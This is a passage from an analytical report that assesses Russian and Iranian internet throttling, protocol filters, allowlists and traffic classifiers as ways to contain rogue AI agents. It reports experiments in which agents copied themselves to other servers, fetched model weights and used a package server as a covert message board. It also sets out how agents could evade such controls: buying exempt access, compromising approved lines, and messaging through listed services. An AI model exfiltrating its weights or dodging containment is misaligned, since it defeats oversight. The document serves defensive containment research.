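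According to the press-freedom group CPJ (2024), the news outlet Meduza reported that the authorities had told the largest operators to expect a limit of 128 kilobits per second, close to the limit for Twitter in 2021. Meduza's source said video at a resolution of 240 lines or lower would still play without extra waiting, according to the Kyiv Independent. It is unclear whether the limit applied to each connection or to each user.

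Charter 97's *YouTube In Russia Slowed Down To Record Low* cites measurements from the analytics company Vigo showing that, between early June and early September, the average time before a video started rose from 1.21 to 11.01 seconds on fixed lines and from 1.76 to 3.83 seconds on mobile networks. YouTube's traffic nearly halved after the first slowdown and halved again in December. By January 2025 it made up 6 to 12% of Russian internet traffic, down from 43% before the throttling.

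According to Epifanova, the slowdown also sent more traffic across the border. Google had placed servers with copies of popular videos inside Russian providers' networks, so much of what people watched never left the country. The slowdown made these servers hard to use, and many people turned to VPNs and watched from servers abroad. Traffic at the largest Moscow exchange point began to rise just as the throttling started. Epifanova attributes the near tripling of Russia's total web traffic during 2024 to the same shift. That seems too large an increase for one cause, given that YouTube had been less than half of all traffic. But some increase is plausible, and it means that slowing one service can increase encrypted traffic across a border.

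The encyclopedia article *Blocking of YouTube in Russia* still listed the slowdown as in force in the summer of 2026, two years after it began. In *Throttling YouTube in Russia*, Klimarev classes it as a special case of blocking. That is a fair description for video, because the service is of little use below a certain speed, though the same limit would barely be noticeable on a text-only site.

### Connections that stall after 16 kilobytes

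In June 2025, Russian providers began to limit how much data a connection could carry, as well as its speed. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, observed the effect. Tremante and Starzak (2025), in *Russian Internet users are unable to access the open Internet*, reported that since 9 June people in Russia had been able to load only the first 16 kilobytes of any item on the sites Cloudflare protects. The cap affected every version of the web's main protocol. It also applied when users connected to Cloudflare's servers outside Russia, which suggests that the equipment was again in the providers' networks, close to users.

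The 16-kilobyte figure rested partly on public reports. Cloudflare's tool for detecting broken connections covers only the first 10 packets, and 16 kilobytes takes 10 to 14, so the tool could detect only some of the stalls. But it did show a jump in failures at the expected stage, at the same time as heavy packet loss.

Mediazona's *The 16‑kilobyte curtain. How Russia’s new data‑capping censorship is throttling Cloudflare* (2025) reports that Russian traffic to Cloudflare fell by half at its lowest, between 13 and 15 June. Very light pages still loaded, but modern sites with many pictures and scripts broke. Analysts saw similar limits on Hetzner and DigitalOcean, two companies that rent out servers. Experts thought the authorities wanted to disrupt the private VPN servers that many Russians ran there and to push Russian businesses towards domestic suppliers.

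At least one network showed the same pattern in November 2026. Red Atlas, a free service that maps which foreign hosting companies are reachable from Russia, tested 689 addresses at 69 companies through the mobile network of the operator MTS. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет по чайной ложке. В сети МТС обнаружили странный механизм блокировки*, reports that transfers stalled at 65 addresses. These included every address tested at five large foreign hosts: 20 at Vultr, 19 at Hetzner, 10 at DigitalOcean, eight at Contabo and seven at OVH. The other was the only address tested at Melbicom, a smaller company. Red Atlas confirmed no stalls at the other 63 companies, though 33 addresses were awaiting another check.

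In a control experiment, the developers tried to download a 256-kilobyte file from a Vultr server. They received 16,384 bytes of usable data in 0.44 seconds, and then the download stalled. From Frankfurt, the whole file downloaded in a hundredth of a second. But 16,384 bytes may not be the equipment's threshold, because it is also the largest block that the usual web encryption handles at once, and a program can't use a block until all of it has arrived. The network had delivered 27,495 bytes, including the data needed to set up the connection. The equipment might be counting packets instead of bytes. An independent researcher suggested in 2025 that connections stalled after about 25 packets in one direction, and the new measurements are consistent with that but don't prove it.

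Uploads also stalled, at between 32,000 and 36,000 bytes on two addresses. This matters for containment because a cap on downloads alone wouldn't stop model weights from leaving.

The developers haven't established the cause or identified the equipment. Connections didn't stall on two other MTS networks, through the operator MegaFon, or from two Russian data centres. The stalls are hard to explain as an accident because they affected all the tested servers of particular foreign companies and almost no others. But the tests cover one network, whose location is unknown, and can't show how many Russians had the same problem.

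A cap like this separates large files from short messages more sharply than a rate limit does. At 140 kilobits per second, a 119-gigabyte model file would still arrive after about eleven weeks. It would never arrive over a connection that stalls at 16 kilobytes, because it is more than seven million times too large. But 16 kilobytes holds about 2,500 words of plain text, enough for an instruction, a stolen password or the details of a payment. The allowance resets with each connection, so the cap limits the size of each exchange but not the number.

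A government could also cap connections only to companies such as Hetzner, Vultr and DigitalOcean, which rent servers to anyone who can pay and are therefore likely places for agents to put copies of themselves abroad. This would make it harder to move weights to rented servers without slowing the rest of the country's traffic. It would also break ordinary websites hosted by those companies, both for people and for agents that work through a browser.

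### Iran's partial reconnection

When Iran ended its shutdown on 26 May 2026, devices reconnected much faster than traffic recovered. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reported that in the first days, the monitoring group NetBlocks put the ability of devices to connect at about 86% of its earlier level, while Kentik put the amount of data transferred at about 40%. The NetBlocks figure may be too high, because a device at Iran's gateway was answering scans on behalf of machines that didn't exist.

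International traffic then rose in steps. It was at 39% of its pre-8 January level in the early hours of 27 May, 49% that night, 53% the next morning and about 60% by midday on 29 May, according to Kentik data compiled by Filterwatch. The head of the state gateway company, TIC, asked for patience and said service would take several days to recover after such a long interruption. But the recovery had levelled off by late June, according to Filterwatch's *From Partial Internet Restoration to Tighter Control Over Data Centers* (2026), so slow repairs can't be the whole explanation.

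Filterwatch concludes that the authorities deliberately kept capacity low when they reopened the gateways. It reports artificial delay, unstable TCP connections, interference with name lookups and severe limits on UDP, a protocol that sends data without waiting for confirmation. Under the formula for TCP speed, doubling the round-trip time halves the speed of a connection, so added delay alone can be effective. Low traffic is weaker evidence of throttling than these direct measurements, because people also use less data when video sites are blocked, data packages cost more or the power fails, all of which happened in Iran during the same months.

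Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, reports that Iran's web traffic, as measured by Cloudflare, rose as high as 90% of its level before the shutdown but then settled at about 59%, roughly where it had been in February, between the two shutdowns. Iran's government had by then declared the internet fully restored. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) rejected that claim in early June because connections were still extremely slow and many platforms remained restricted.

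Later accounts are similar. Filterwatch (2026) found that in July people were connected but could exchange little data, connections kept dropping and pages loaded slowly. Gooya News' *اختلال گسترده اینترنت؛ «باز چه خوابی برای ما دیده‌اند؟»* (2026) published messages from users in several cities who said in August that speeds had fallen again, in some places so far that even Google was hard to open. One message said that only customers of "Internet Pro", the state's unrestricted service for approved users, could still connect to VPNs. These are individual complaints, and some of the users blamed power cuts. Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس* (2026) reported that in October the American organisation Freedom House lowered Iran's internet freedom score from 13 to 9 out of 100, though the score covers far more than speed.

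Reducing traffic to 60% of normal would do almost nothing to contain model weights. If a country normally exchanged 1 terabit per second with the rest of the world, the remaining 600 gigabits per second could carry a 119-gigabyte file every 1.6 seconds. As during the shutdowns, the capacity of individual lines matters more than the national total.

Agents would most likely run in data centres, where restrictions lasted longer than on home connections. In early July, more than a month after the reopening, Iranian data centres still had less foreign access than before January. Filterwatch reports that they had to verify their customers' identities to get a stable connection. The authorities reportedly also planned to record who bought each server and which addresses it used.

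## Blocking kinds of traffic and admitting only listed destinations

Unlike throttling, a filter stops some traffic completely and lets the rest pass at full speed. It can block only what is on a list (a blocklist) or everything except what is on a list (an allowlist). Iran and Russia both relied on blocklists for years and have moved towards allowlists. dekoder's *Whitelist (Internetzensur)* (2026) dates the change in Russia from about 2024.

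The difference matters most for new destinations. An agent with money could rent a server abroad within minutes. A blocklist leaves that server reachable until somebody notices it, and by then the agent may have rented another. An allowlist keeps the server unreachable until somebody approves it, but also blocks every harmless service nobody thought to list.

### How equipment recognises a protocol

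Besides the addresses, a packet normally carries a number showing whether it uses TCP, UDP or something else, and a port number that identifies the program on the receiving computer that should get the data. By convention, name lookups go to port 53, unencrypted web pages to port 80 and encrypted ones to port 443. A filter that reads only these numbers is fast and takes little computing power, but programs don't have to use the usual ports.

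DPI equipment can also check whether a connection's contents match the kind of traffic expected on its port. An unencrypted web request starts with a readable command and names the site. An encrypted web connection starts with an opening message in a fixed format and only later becomes unreadable. VPN and remote-login programs tend to open their connections differently, so the equipment can often detect within the first few packets that a connection on port 443 isn't web traffic.

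A connection's format doesn't show its purpose. Someone reading the news, a company backing up its files and an agent sending out stolen passwords can all use ordinary encrypted web connections, and a protocol filter lets all three through.

### Iran's "stealth" blackout of June 2025

Iran's foreign connections became unstable after Israel attacked the country on 13 June 2025. On 18 June they failed almost completely, although Iran's routes stayed up. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (Aryapour, 2025) attributes much of the disruption to a protocol allowlist. In tests from fixed and mobile connections inside Iran, name lookups and web traffic on the usual ports generally reached foreign servers. Everything else that Aryapour tried, including remote login and a common type of VPN, got no reply.

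Web traffic also had to pass a blocklist. For more than 90% of the banned sites in the test, a name lookup returned a false address. If a browser still requested a banned site, the equipment sent back a block page or broke off the connection. At every provider tested, Aryapour traced this interference to the same step on the path, just beyond Iran's gateways.

This account is hard to reconcile with a near-total blackout, because if web traffic had still been crossing the border, Iranians could have kept reading foreign sites that weren't banned. Aryapour doesn't say which days the tests ran or how many connections they used.

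Measurements from the days before and after are better documented. *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* reports tests of Iran's censorship that Anonymous, Niere and colleagues happened to be running when the war began. They exchanged requests between a server they had rented in Iran and their own server in Germany. The requests carried the names of 9,000 popular sites, and they counted a site as censored if more than half of the attempts for it failed. The table shows the share of sites censored under each protocol.

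| Traffic | Before 13 June | Just before the shutdown | After 25 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup over UDP | 15% | 17% | 89% |
| Name lookup over TCP | 15% | 97% | 15% |
| Unencrypted web | 15% | 19% | 16% |
| Encrypted web over TCP | 15% | 17% | 15% |
| Encrypted web over QUIC | 0% | 100% | 100% |

QUIC is a newer way of carrying encrypted web traffic. It runs over UDP and hides more of the exchange than the older method does.

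Just before the shutdown, ordinary web traffic and ordinary name lookups were working almost as usual, but QUIC and the less common kind of name lookup had failed. This fits a protocol filter much like the one Aryapour describes. Between 13:10 and 14:00 UTC on 18 June, however, the Iranian server became unreachable and stayed unreachable for a week. Cloudflare saw web traffic nationwide fall to nearly nothing by 20:00 UTC that day.

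Iran most likely filtered by protocol in the days around the blackout and blocked nearly all traffic at its height. The filter was not new; Aryapour cites research from 2020 that had already found Iran allowing only domain name lookups and web traffic.

Anonymous and colleagues could still log in to their server remotely between 13 and 18 June, though the sessions were unstable, whereas Aryapour found remote login connections blocked. Both findings could be right, because Aryapour tested connections going out of Iran and Anonymous and colleagues tested connections coming in. Anonymous and colleagues had only one server, and parts of the country regained service several days before it did. The 89% failure rate for name lookups afterwards probably reflects general trouble with UDP, since it didn't depend on which site the request named.

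One foreign site, GitHub, remained reachable during the shutdown because the allowlist included one of its addresses. Iranians used the site, where programmers store and discuss code, to share news about the blackout and ways around it. The agents in OpenAI's tests similarly used a software package server as a message board. Any listed site that lets visitors post can carry messages, even if it was listed for another purpose.

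### QUIC and IPv6 at the turn of 2026

Iran must have lifted the QUIC block after June 2025, because by December HTTP/3, the version of the web's protocol that runs over QUIC, made up as much as 40% of requests from two large networks. Belson found that the share on the mobile operator Irancell dropped to 5% at 20:00 UTC on 31 December and kept falling. On TCI, the main fixed-line network, it began falling on 1 January and was below 5% from the morning of 3 January. The full shutdown followed on 8 January.

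Blocking QUIC has little effect on most users, because a browser that can't use it normally falls back on the older method over TCP. The authorities' equipment can inspect that traffic more easily. The withdrawal of nearly all IPv6 routes hours before the January shutdown may have served the same purpose. IPv6 was a tiny part of Iran's traffic by volume, but Cloudflare's data put it at about 12% of the traffic from people rather than automated programs. That share fell to about 2% after the withdrawal and had almost disappeared by 13:30 UTC.

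A leaked document suggests that officials had planned such steps. According to ASL19's *From Blackout to Whitelist*, the document recommends suspending IPv6, UDP and ICMP (a protocol for error messages and connection tests) during a crisis. It also calls for operators to install rules for recognising forbidden protocols, then enforce the state's own name lookup, and then filter by site name and address range before they restore foreign access.

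Anonymous and colleagues think that changes like the loss of QUIC could give early warning of a shutdown. There are two examples from Iran, in June 2025 and January 2026. But the first came five days into a war, when a shutdown was unsurprising.

A protocol filter alone would do little to contain agents, because a government can't block encrypted web traffic without breaking most of the internet. An agent can use that traffic to reach online services, send messages and upload files at full speed. In Palisade Research's experiments, some agents fetched model weights from a public website. The filter would hinder direct remote login to foreign servers and programs that exchange files without a website. Its main use is to push traffic into a few formats that other filters can sort by destination.

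### Admitting a handful of foreign services

Iran's authorities restored some online services before others when they began to reopen the internet in January 2026. Google Search was back on the two largest mobile networks by the afternoon of 17 January, while Gmail and Google's video calls stayed blocked or barely worked, according to Filterwatch. Google Maps and online spreadsheets returned about a week later. YouTube still hadn't recovered in mid-February. Google Search had also returned well before Maps in June 2025.

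The same company runs all of these services, so the filter was distinguishing them by site name or by particular address. The order in which services were restored also matters for containment. An agent with only search can find out what is on the web, but it can't open most of the results or leave a message there for another copy of itself. Email and shared spreadsheets let users leave text or files for someone else to collect.

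### Russia's list for mobile networks

Russia runs the largest allowlist in regular use. In 2025 the authorities began cutting off mobile internet, officially as a defence against drones, and that autumn they introduced a list of services that must keep working during the cuts. The monitoring project Na Svyazi counts 77 regions where the list has been used, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026).

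The digital development ministry compiles the list, starting with the most popular online services in Russia and adding proposals from federal and regional authorities. It needs the agreement of the security agencies. By 12 November 2026 the list had more than 900 services, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026).

According to Lifehacker's *Какие сайты входят в белый список в России*, the April version of Russia's whitelist includes government portals, several large banks, state news media, supermarkets, taxi firms and dozens of apps for monitoring blood sugar. It also includes the services of Yandex and VK, Russia's two big internet companies, as well as the social network VKontakte, Mail.ru and the messaging app Max. Nearly all the entries are Russian.

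How often the list is in force depends on the region. In 2026, about a third of mobile sessions in central Russia were unrestricted, while 90% of those in border regions were limited to the list, according to figures from the analytics company Vigo reported by Kommersant.

The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in November that the list had nearly reached its technical limit because of constraints on mobile operators. He didn't explain those constraints in the remarks Kommersant quotes. One service may use many addresses and change them often, so a list of 900 services could require the operators' equipment to handle a far longer list of addresses. This limit may be specific to that equipment. Ordinary internet routers hold around a million routes, and a filter at an international gateway might handle a much longer list than one inside a mobile network.

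### Neighbours at the same address

The ministry's orders suggest that operators apply the list at least partly by address. Filtering by address is simple because every packet carries one, but many websites share an address. A hosting company, a content delivery network or a company that shields sites from attack may serve hundreds of customers from a single address. If 200 sites share an address and one of them is on the list, the filter admits the other 199 as well.

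In August 2026 the ministry told all three types of company to move listed services into separate subnets (continuous ranges of addresses), under a plan that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had approved. Operators could then admit a whole range, knowing it held only approved services. The ministry wrote in its letter that it aimed to stop organisations without approval from using listed addresses, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026).

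A source in the same report described a second problem that separate ranges don't solve. Hosting companies check a site when it signs up, but the owner can change it afterwards, so a site registered as an online shop can later offer a VPN. Keeping an allowlist accurate therefore means checking approved sites repeatedly, and 900 services are already a lot to check.

Filtering by site name avoids the problem of shared addresses, but it needs DPI, and the equipment has to rely on a name that the sender supplies. Loose matching rules also cause mistakes. When Russia throttled every name that contained "t.co", it slowed Microsoft and Reddit as well as Twitter. On an allowlist, the same error would let unapproved sites through.

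The Russian list has two large gaps as a model for containing rogue AI. It applies to mobile phones, whereas agents would mostly run on servers in data centres, which have fixed lines. It also admits services because Russians need them, and several of these let users send each other messages and files. Two agents with accounts on a listed email or messaging service could use it to keep in touch.

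A list for containment would need a different test for admission, based on what visitors can leave on a site. A page of medical guidelines that visitors can only read is fairly safe to list. A payment service is riskier, and listing a file-sharing site would defeat the purpose of containment.

### White SIM cards and Internet Pro

Iran also admits traffic according to who sends it, and has done so since at least April 2018, when the authorities had just banned the messaging app Telegram. *The New Map of Tiered Internet Access in Iran* (Saremifar, 2026) reports that officials approved unfiltered internet that month for 100 journalists, who had to submit their identity details, employer and mobile number. Holders of white SIM cards, which provide mobile lines exempt from filtering, now include officials, state media staff and other people close to the government.

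ASL19 argues that two state databases together allow the authorities to set a separate level of access for each subscriber. One links every SIM card to a national identity number, and the other registers devices.

President Masoud Pezeshkian promised in December 2025 to abolish the privilege. He said he had ordered officials to turn the white lines "black as well", according to Iran International (2026). But white SIM cards were still working when the second shutdown of 2026 began on 28 February.

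Internet Pro, the paid service for approved users, went on sale three days before that shutdown. The Supreme National Security Council had approved it after businesses complained about their losses in January. The mobile operator MCCI (also known as MCI) sold it first, and two other operators followed.

Filterwatch's *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026) describes how people apply. Applicants need a business, a professional licence or a trader's card, and they submit their documents through the operator's website. The operator checks that the SIM card is registered to the same national identity number. Some merchants must also go to the Chamber of Commerce in person. Successful applicants sign a statement accepting responsibility for how they use the connection, and typically get a fixed IP address. The authorities can therefore trace what each of them does online.

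Accounts differ widely on what buyers get. Filterwatch's *The Digital Frontline* describes the first version as unfiltered internet, limited to 500 users. In May, Euronews (2026) reported access to a fixed set of foreign platforms, typically no more than ten. Three MCCI customers told Filterwatch in April that they could use WhatsApp but not Telegram, while Euronews found both generally stable in May.

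Much of the disagreement probably arises because Internet Pro is several products. Saremifar describes an unofficial table of access classes that researchers pieced together. Some of its entries follow.

| Class | What it reportedly opens |
|---|---|
| "White" | Apparently everything |
| Journalists, first group | WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram, X and YouTube |
| Journalists, second group | The same without WhatsApp |
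| Business support | Three protocols for linking private networks |
| Ordinary users | Most protocols, with the usual banned sites still blocked |

The business class is the most important for containment. Its three protocols, IPsec, GRE and L2TP, wrap other traffic and carry it to another network, as a VPN does. Companies use them to connect a branch office to headquarters or to reach their own servers abroad. IPsec also encrypts the traffic, so equipment at the border can't read it. A foreign office at the far end could pass the traffic on to any destination, so in practice the class may be among the widest exemptions in the table, even though it lists no foreign platforms.

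### How exempt access reached the black market

Iran's checks on users soon failed to limit access to approved people. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war, Telegram channels that sell VPNs were advertising a code that anyone on MCCI's network could dial to buy unfiltered access for about 40,000 tomans per gigabyte. The code belonged to an internal MCCI project for selected groups, and according to Filterwatch, people at companies that help run the state's filtering may have leaked it. MCCI disabled the published codes, but sources told Filterwatch that the project continued with new ones.

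Internet Pro also reached people it was not meant for. Filterwatch found little sign that anyone enforced the rule limiting it to organisations, so anyone with a business licence and enough money could usually get it. Lister and Karimi report in *Iran's two-tier internet access fuels anger and exposes cracks in the regime* that SIM cards with the service turned up on the black market. The head of the judiciary, Gholamhossein Mohseni Ejei, called on prosecutors to act against corrupt access, and a state inspection body summoned MCCI's chief executive. According to Iran International, sellers asked up to 120 million rials for a 50-gigabyte package officially priced at about 20 million, and advertised white SIM cards from 440 million.

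From the second week of the war, people also sold ready-made connection settings that gave access to the open internet. Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and users in Iran for *The price of access* and put the price at 4 to 7 million rials per gigabyte. That was 40 to 70 times the pre-war cost of getting around the filters, about 100,000 rials per gigabyte. Payande suspects that these connections ran through a small number of controlled gateways. If so, some of the people in charge of the exemptions may have been selling them, though ten interviews can't establish that.

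High prices kept ordinary Iranians offline but would hardly stop an agent with money. A million tomans was worth about $12, judging by the wages that Lister and Karimi quote. At 40,000 tomans per gigabyte, sending a 119-gigabyte model file would have cost about 4.8 million tomans, or $57. At the black-market prices Payande reports, it would have cost about $570 to $1,000. Even $1,000 is small compared with the price of the hardware needed to run a model of that size.

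### Every exemption is an open path

An allowlist of users is only as secure as its least secure user. Even if 999 of 1,000 approved companies are careful, an agent that gains the use of the remaining company's line can send model weights abroad as fast as that line allows.

The agent could pay for that use. Because of the identity checks, it would need a person or company to apply on its behalf or resell access, and Iran's black market shows that plenty of people will. The buyers there were human, but a reseller who deals with customers over a messaging app may not know or care whether a customer is human.

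The agent could also break into a computer at an approved company and send traffic from there. Approved companies would presumably be harder to break into than the undefended servers in Palisade's experiments, but the agent could choose the company with the weakest security. Its traffic would then come from an approved line and address, so a filter that checks only the user would let it through.

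Several precautions would reduce these risks. Internet Pro's fixed addresses and monitoring make misuse easier to trace, and the authorities can cancel a single line without affecting the others. Payande describes a stricter arrangement that gave some Iranian businesses access only at a set place and for a limited time. Exempt lines can also be slow or capped. A clinic that only needs to look up drug doses could manage with a slow line, or possibly even with a cap like Russia's 16-kilobyte limit if the service used very small pages. Iran gave its exempt users fast lines because they wanted to make video calls and run businesses.

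All of these precautions depend on whoever controls the list, and a non-cooperating government could put the agents' data centre on it. It might do so because it finds the agents useful, or without knowing, if the agents rent space from a company that has an exemption for other reasons. A government that only doubts the foreign evidence might agree to leave the data centre off the list, because that is a smaller step than switching the data centre off.

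If foreign networks kept the list instead, they could list either users inside the country or destinations outside it. Listing users would leave them dependent on the host government, because they couldn't see which machines were behind an approved address. If they approved a hospital's address, the government could connect the agents' servers there the next day. A list of foreign destinations is harder for the host government to undermine, because the sites are abroad, where the governments behind the restriction can inspect them and have one removed if agents start using it as a meeting place.

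## Can a filter pick out the traffic of AI agents?

Filtering by destination, user or protocol affects everyone in the blocked category. A filter that could recognise rogue agents would do less damage, because it could drop only their connections. Researchers have found that encrypted traffic reveals a lot about language models and the agents built on them. But most of their experiments cover known systems, and even a very accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when its target is rare.

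### What agents' traffic looks like from outside

Destinations are the easiest to use of the clues that encryption leaves visible. Many agents depend on a model hosted by a commercial provider, so they keep contacting that provider's addresses. An agent looking for model weights may contact a repository such as Hugging Face, and one looking for another server may contact a cloud host. But people and ordinary software use all of these services too.

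Agents that research a question also visit many sites in quick succession. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that agents visited 70 to 140 domains for a single question. They argue that these bursts make the agents easy to distinguish from human browsing, but they didn't test this, because they worked with sessions they had already isolated. An agent that is only passing a password to another copy of itself would not need to visit many sites, so it would not produce such a burst.

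Traffic volume is of little use for identifying text exchanges with a language model. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) puts the average prompt and response at 7,593 bytes, comparable with email and web browsing.

The spacing of packets is more distinctive. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many services stream these as the model produces them, so an answer arrives as a long run of small packets. In *MINT* (2026), Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with models from three providers. Streamed text arrived in bursts typically about 10 milliseconds apart, whereas a file download flows at a nearly constant rate and a video refills the player's buffer at intervals. But text answers sent all at once resembled file downloads. A coding agent mixed several patterns in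 one session, and Nguyen and colleagues left it out of their model.

### Recognising models and topics through encryption

Encryption doesn't hide how long a message is, and in *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used this to identify the topics of conversations with AI models. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each 100 times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to find the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and timing of the encrypted data.

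A classifier's recall is the share of targets it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each target. For 17 of the 28 models, precision was 100% at a recall of 5 to 20%. At a recall of 50%, precision stayed at 100% for eight of those models and fell to 10.5% or less for the other nine.

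The 100% precision figures are uncertain. Four models had a precision of exactly 10.5%, which the projection would give if the test contained about 2,340 unrelated questions and the classifier wrongly flagged one. A figure of 100% would then mean no errors in about 2,340 questions, which is compatible with a true error rate as high as 1 in 800. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading.

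The streams have also changed since then. Microsoft's public announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), reports that the company worked with several vendors to reduce the risk. Any classifier trained on a commercial service must be retrained when the service changes.

Classifiers can also tell models apart. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran ten downloadable models themselves and recorded 60,000 exchanges. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. This was a closed-world test, in which all the traffic came from models the classifier had been trained on. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when the researchers changed the wording of the prompts.

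The same team recorded groups of two to five agents working together on ten kinds of task. A classifier identified the task with up to 90.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 83% when the classifier was trained and tested on groups organised the same way, but 52% when it was trained on groups with a central planner and tested on groups without one, or the reverse. The classifier used only traffic between the agents and their model. The observer couldn't see the messages between agents, which a filter against coordination would have to catch.

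### Recognising agents

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identified 50 agents from the encrypted traffic between each agent and its user. Their system scored 0.866 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The median score stayed above 0.80 when the test included agents that were not in the training data. The method relies on traffic between an agent and its user, and a rogue agent may have no user.

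Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, studied a problem closer to the one a filter at a border would face. They recorded all the traffic of 3,114 agent runs, which included three kinds of misuse, such as attacking a deliberately insecure web shop. All 13 existing classifiers they tested separated malicious runs from harmless ones with more than 90% accuracy, but a program that called every run harmless would have scored 90.4%, because the test set had 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones. Seven of the 13 caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. One of the better ones caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged two harmless runs.

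Four classifiers caught nearly all the attacks on the web shop but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Attacking a website produces unusual requests, but writing malicious code produces much the same traffic as writing any other code.

Websites can recognise agents far better than a network operator can. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) distinguished all six agents it tested from people and from one another. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) separated six agents, human visitors and older web crawlers with 100% accuracy. Both studies used details such as browser settings, and the second also used mouse movements. These details travel inside the encrypted connection, so the visited site can read them but equipment at the border can't.

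A network operator can usually read the opening message of an encrypted connection. Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, used only features of that message to tell bots from people, with 98.6% accuracy. But the message mainly identifies the software that opened the connection, and a rogue agent may use the same software as a harmless program. Fayolle and colleagues cite estimates that bots make up 30 to 50% of web traffic, so a filter that blocked every bot would block a large part of the web's normal traffic.

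### Agents that run their own model

Much of this research depends on traffic between a model and its user. A rogue agent may run its model on the same server as the software that carries out its commands, as the copies in Palisade Research's experiments did. Its requests to the model then never reach the border. Only its communication with outside machines does, such as when it loads web pages or fetches files.

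To measure how much the model traffic matters, Li and colleagues trained eight classifiers to recognise which of five kinds of activity an agent was carrying out, then removed the model traffic and trained them again. Average accuracy fell by only 4.3 percentage points, and the classifiers still scored between 39% and 63%, so the remaining traffic carries information about the agent's activity. But an agent had produced every recording, so Li and colleagues did not test whether the classifiers could tell an agent from a person or a backup program.

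Training data would also be hard to get, because nobody has labelled recordings of a rogue agent running on its own servers. Researchers could record substitutes in a laboratory, but Pouryousef and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they changed just how agents organised their work. Harmless agents also send ordinary web requests. A rogue agent differs from them in who controls it, and that may not affect the size or timing of its packets.

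Software on the agent's own machine could collect more information. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes monitoring tools that record which program opened each connection. A rule could then flag a program that looks up a model provider's address and then opens a command line. Such tools need the cooperation of whoever runs the machine, which foreign governments wouldn't have in a non-cooperating state.

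### The base-rate problem

Suppose a billion connections cross a country's border each day and 1 in 100,000 belongs to a rogue agent. Suppose also that a filter catches 99% of the agents' connections and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others.

| | Connections per day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Everyone else | 999,990,000 | 999,990 |

The filter flags about 100 innocent connections for each correct one, so its precision is only about 1%. In general, if b is the share of connections that belong to rogue agents, r is the recall and f is the share of innocent connections wrongly flagged,

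false alarms per correct alarm = f × (1 − b) ÷ (r × b)

Raising recall (r) from 99% to 100% changes the result by only 1%. To cut false alarms to one per correct alarm, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about 1 innocent connection in 100,000.

Even the assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) tested classifiers on traffic from real users of Tor, a network that hides which websites people visit. The best classifier recognised visits to target pages with 95.6% precision and 92.2% recall when about 1 visit in 11 was to a target page. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the other visits. If only 1 visit in 100,000 were to a target page, the same classifier would raise about 460 false alarms for each correct one, and its precision would fall to 0.2%. Recognising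 agents is a different task from recognising web pages, but the rarity of targets lowers precision in the same way.

The tests on agents are too small to establish an error rate this low. Several of the classifiers that Li and colleagues tested flagged none of the 189 harmless runs, but their true error rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

A filter could combine evidence from several connections. If 1 machine in 100,000 were rogue and the filter's errors were independent, requiring two flags from the same machine would leave only about one false alarm for every ten correct alarms. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a harmless program that resembles an agent once is likely to do so every time.

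Narrowing the search would help more reliably. If agents accounted for 1 in 100 connections from one data centre, the original filter would raise about ten correct alarms for each false one. But investigators would first have to know which data centre to watch, and if they knew that, they could block its addresses without a classifier.

### Large files are easier to single out than messages

Model weights are so large that few other transfers look like them. Suppose 1,000 transfers of more than 100 gigabytes leave the country each day and one of them carries model weights. With the same error rates as before, a filter would raise about one false alarm for each correct alarm.

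No published test shows that a classifier can tell encrypted weights from an encrypted backup that accurately. But even without a classifier, officials would have 1,000 transfers to look into instead of about a million flagged connections. The true number of large transfers could be much higher in a country with many data centres. The equipment would also have to add up everything a line sends, because one transfer may use several connections.

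A filter also has more time to notice and stop the transfer of a large file, since a large model's weights take hours to send even on a fast line. A one-kilobyte message is over after about one packet, but the classifiers need a sequence of packets to find a pattern. Even with a website's fuller view of the traffic, Kang and colleagues needed three requests to reach an F1 score above 0.6.

The filter in the example above also lets through 100 of the agents' connections each day, and each could carry a stolen password or an instruction.

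### Blocking destinations or limiting everyone's volume

Governments could block the destinations that agents are likely to need instead of trying to recognise the agents themselves, and accept the harm to everyone else who uses those destinations. Blocking model providers would stop agents that depend on a commercial model, but not agents that have their own. A cooperative provider could instead close the agents' accounts, with less harm to others. Blocking repositories would make new weights harder to obtain, and blocking cloud hosts would cut agents off from copies on rented servers abroad. Errors in the blocklist would add to the damage, as Russia's loose "t.co" rule did.

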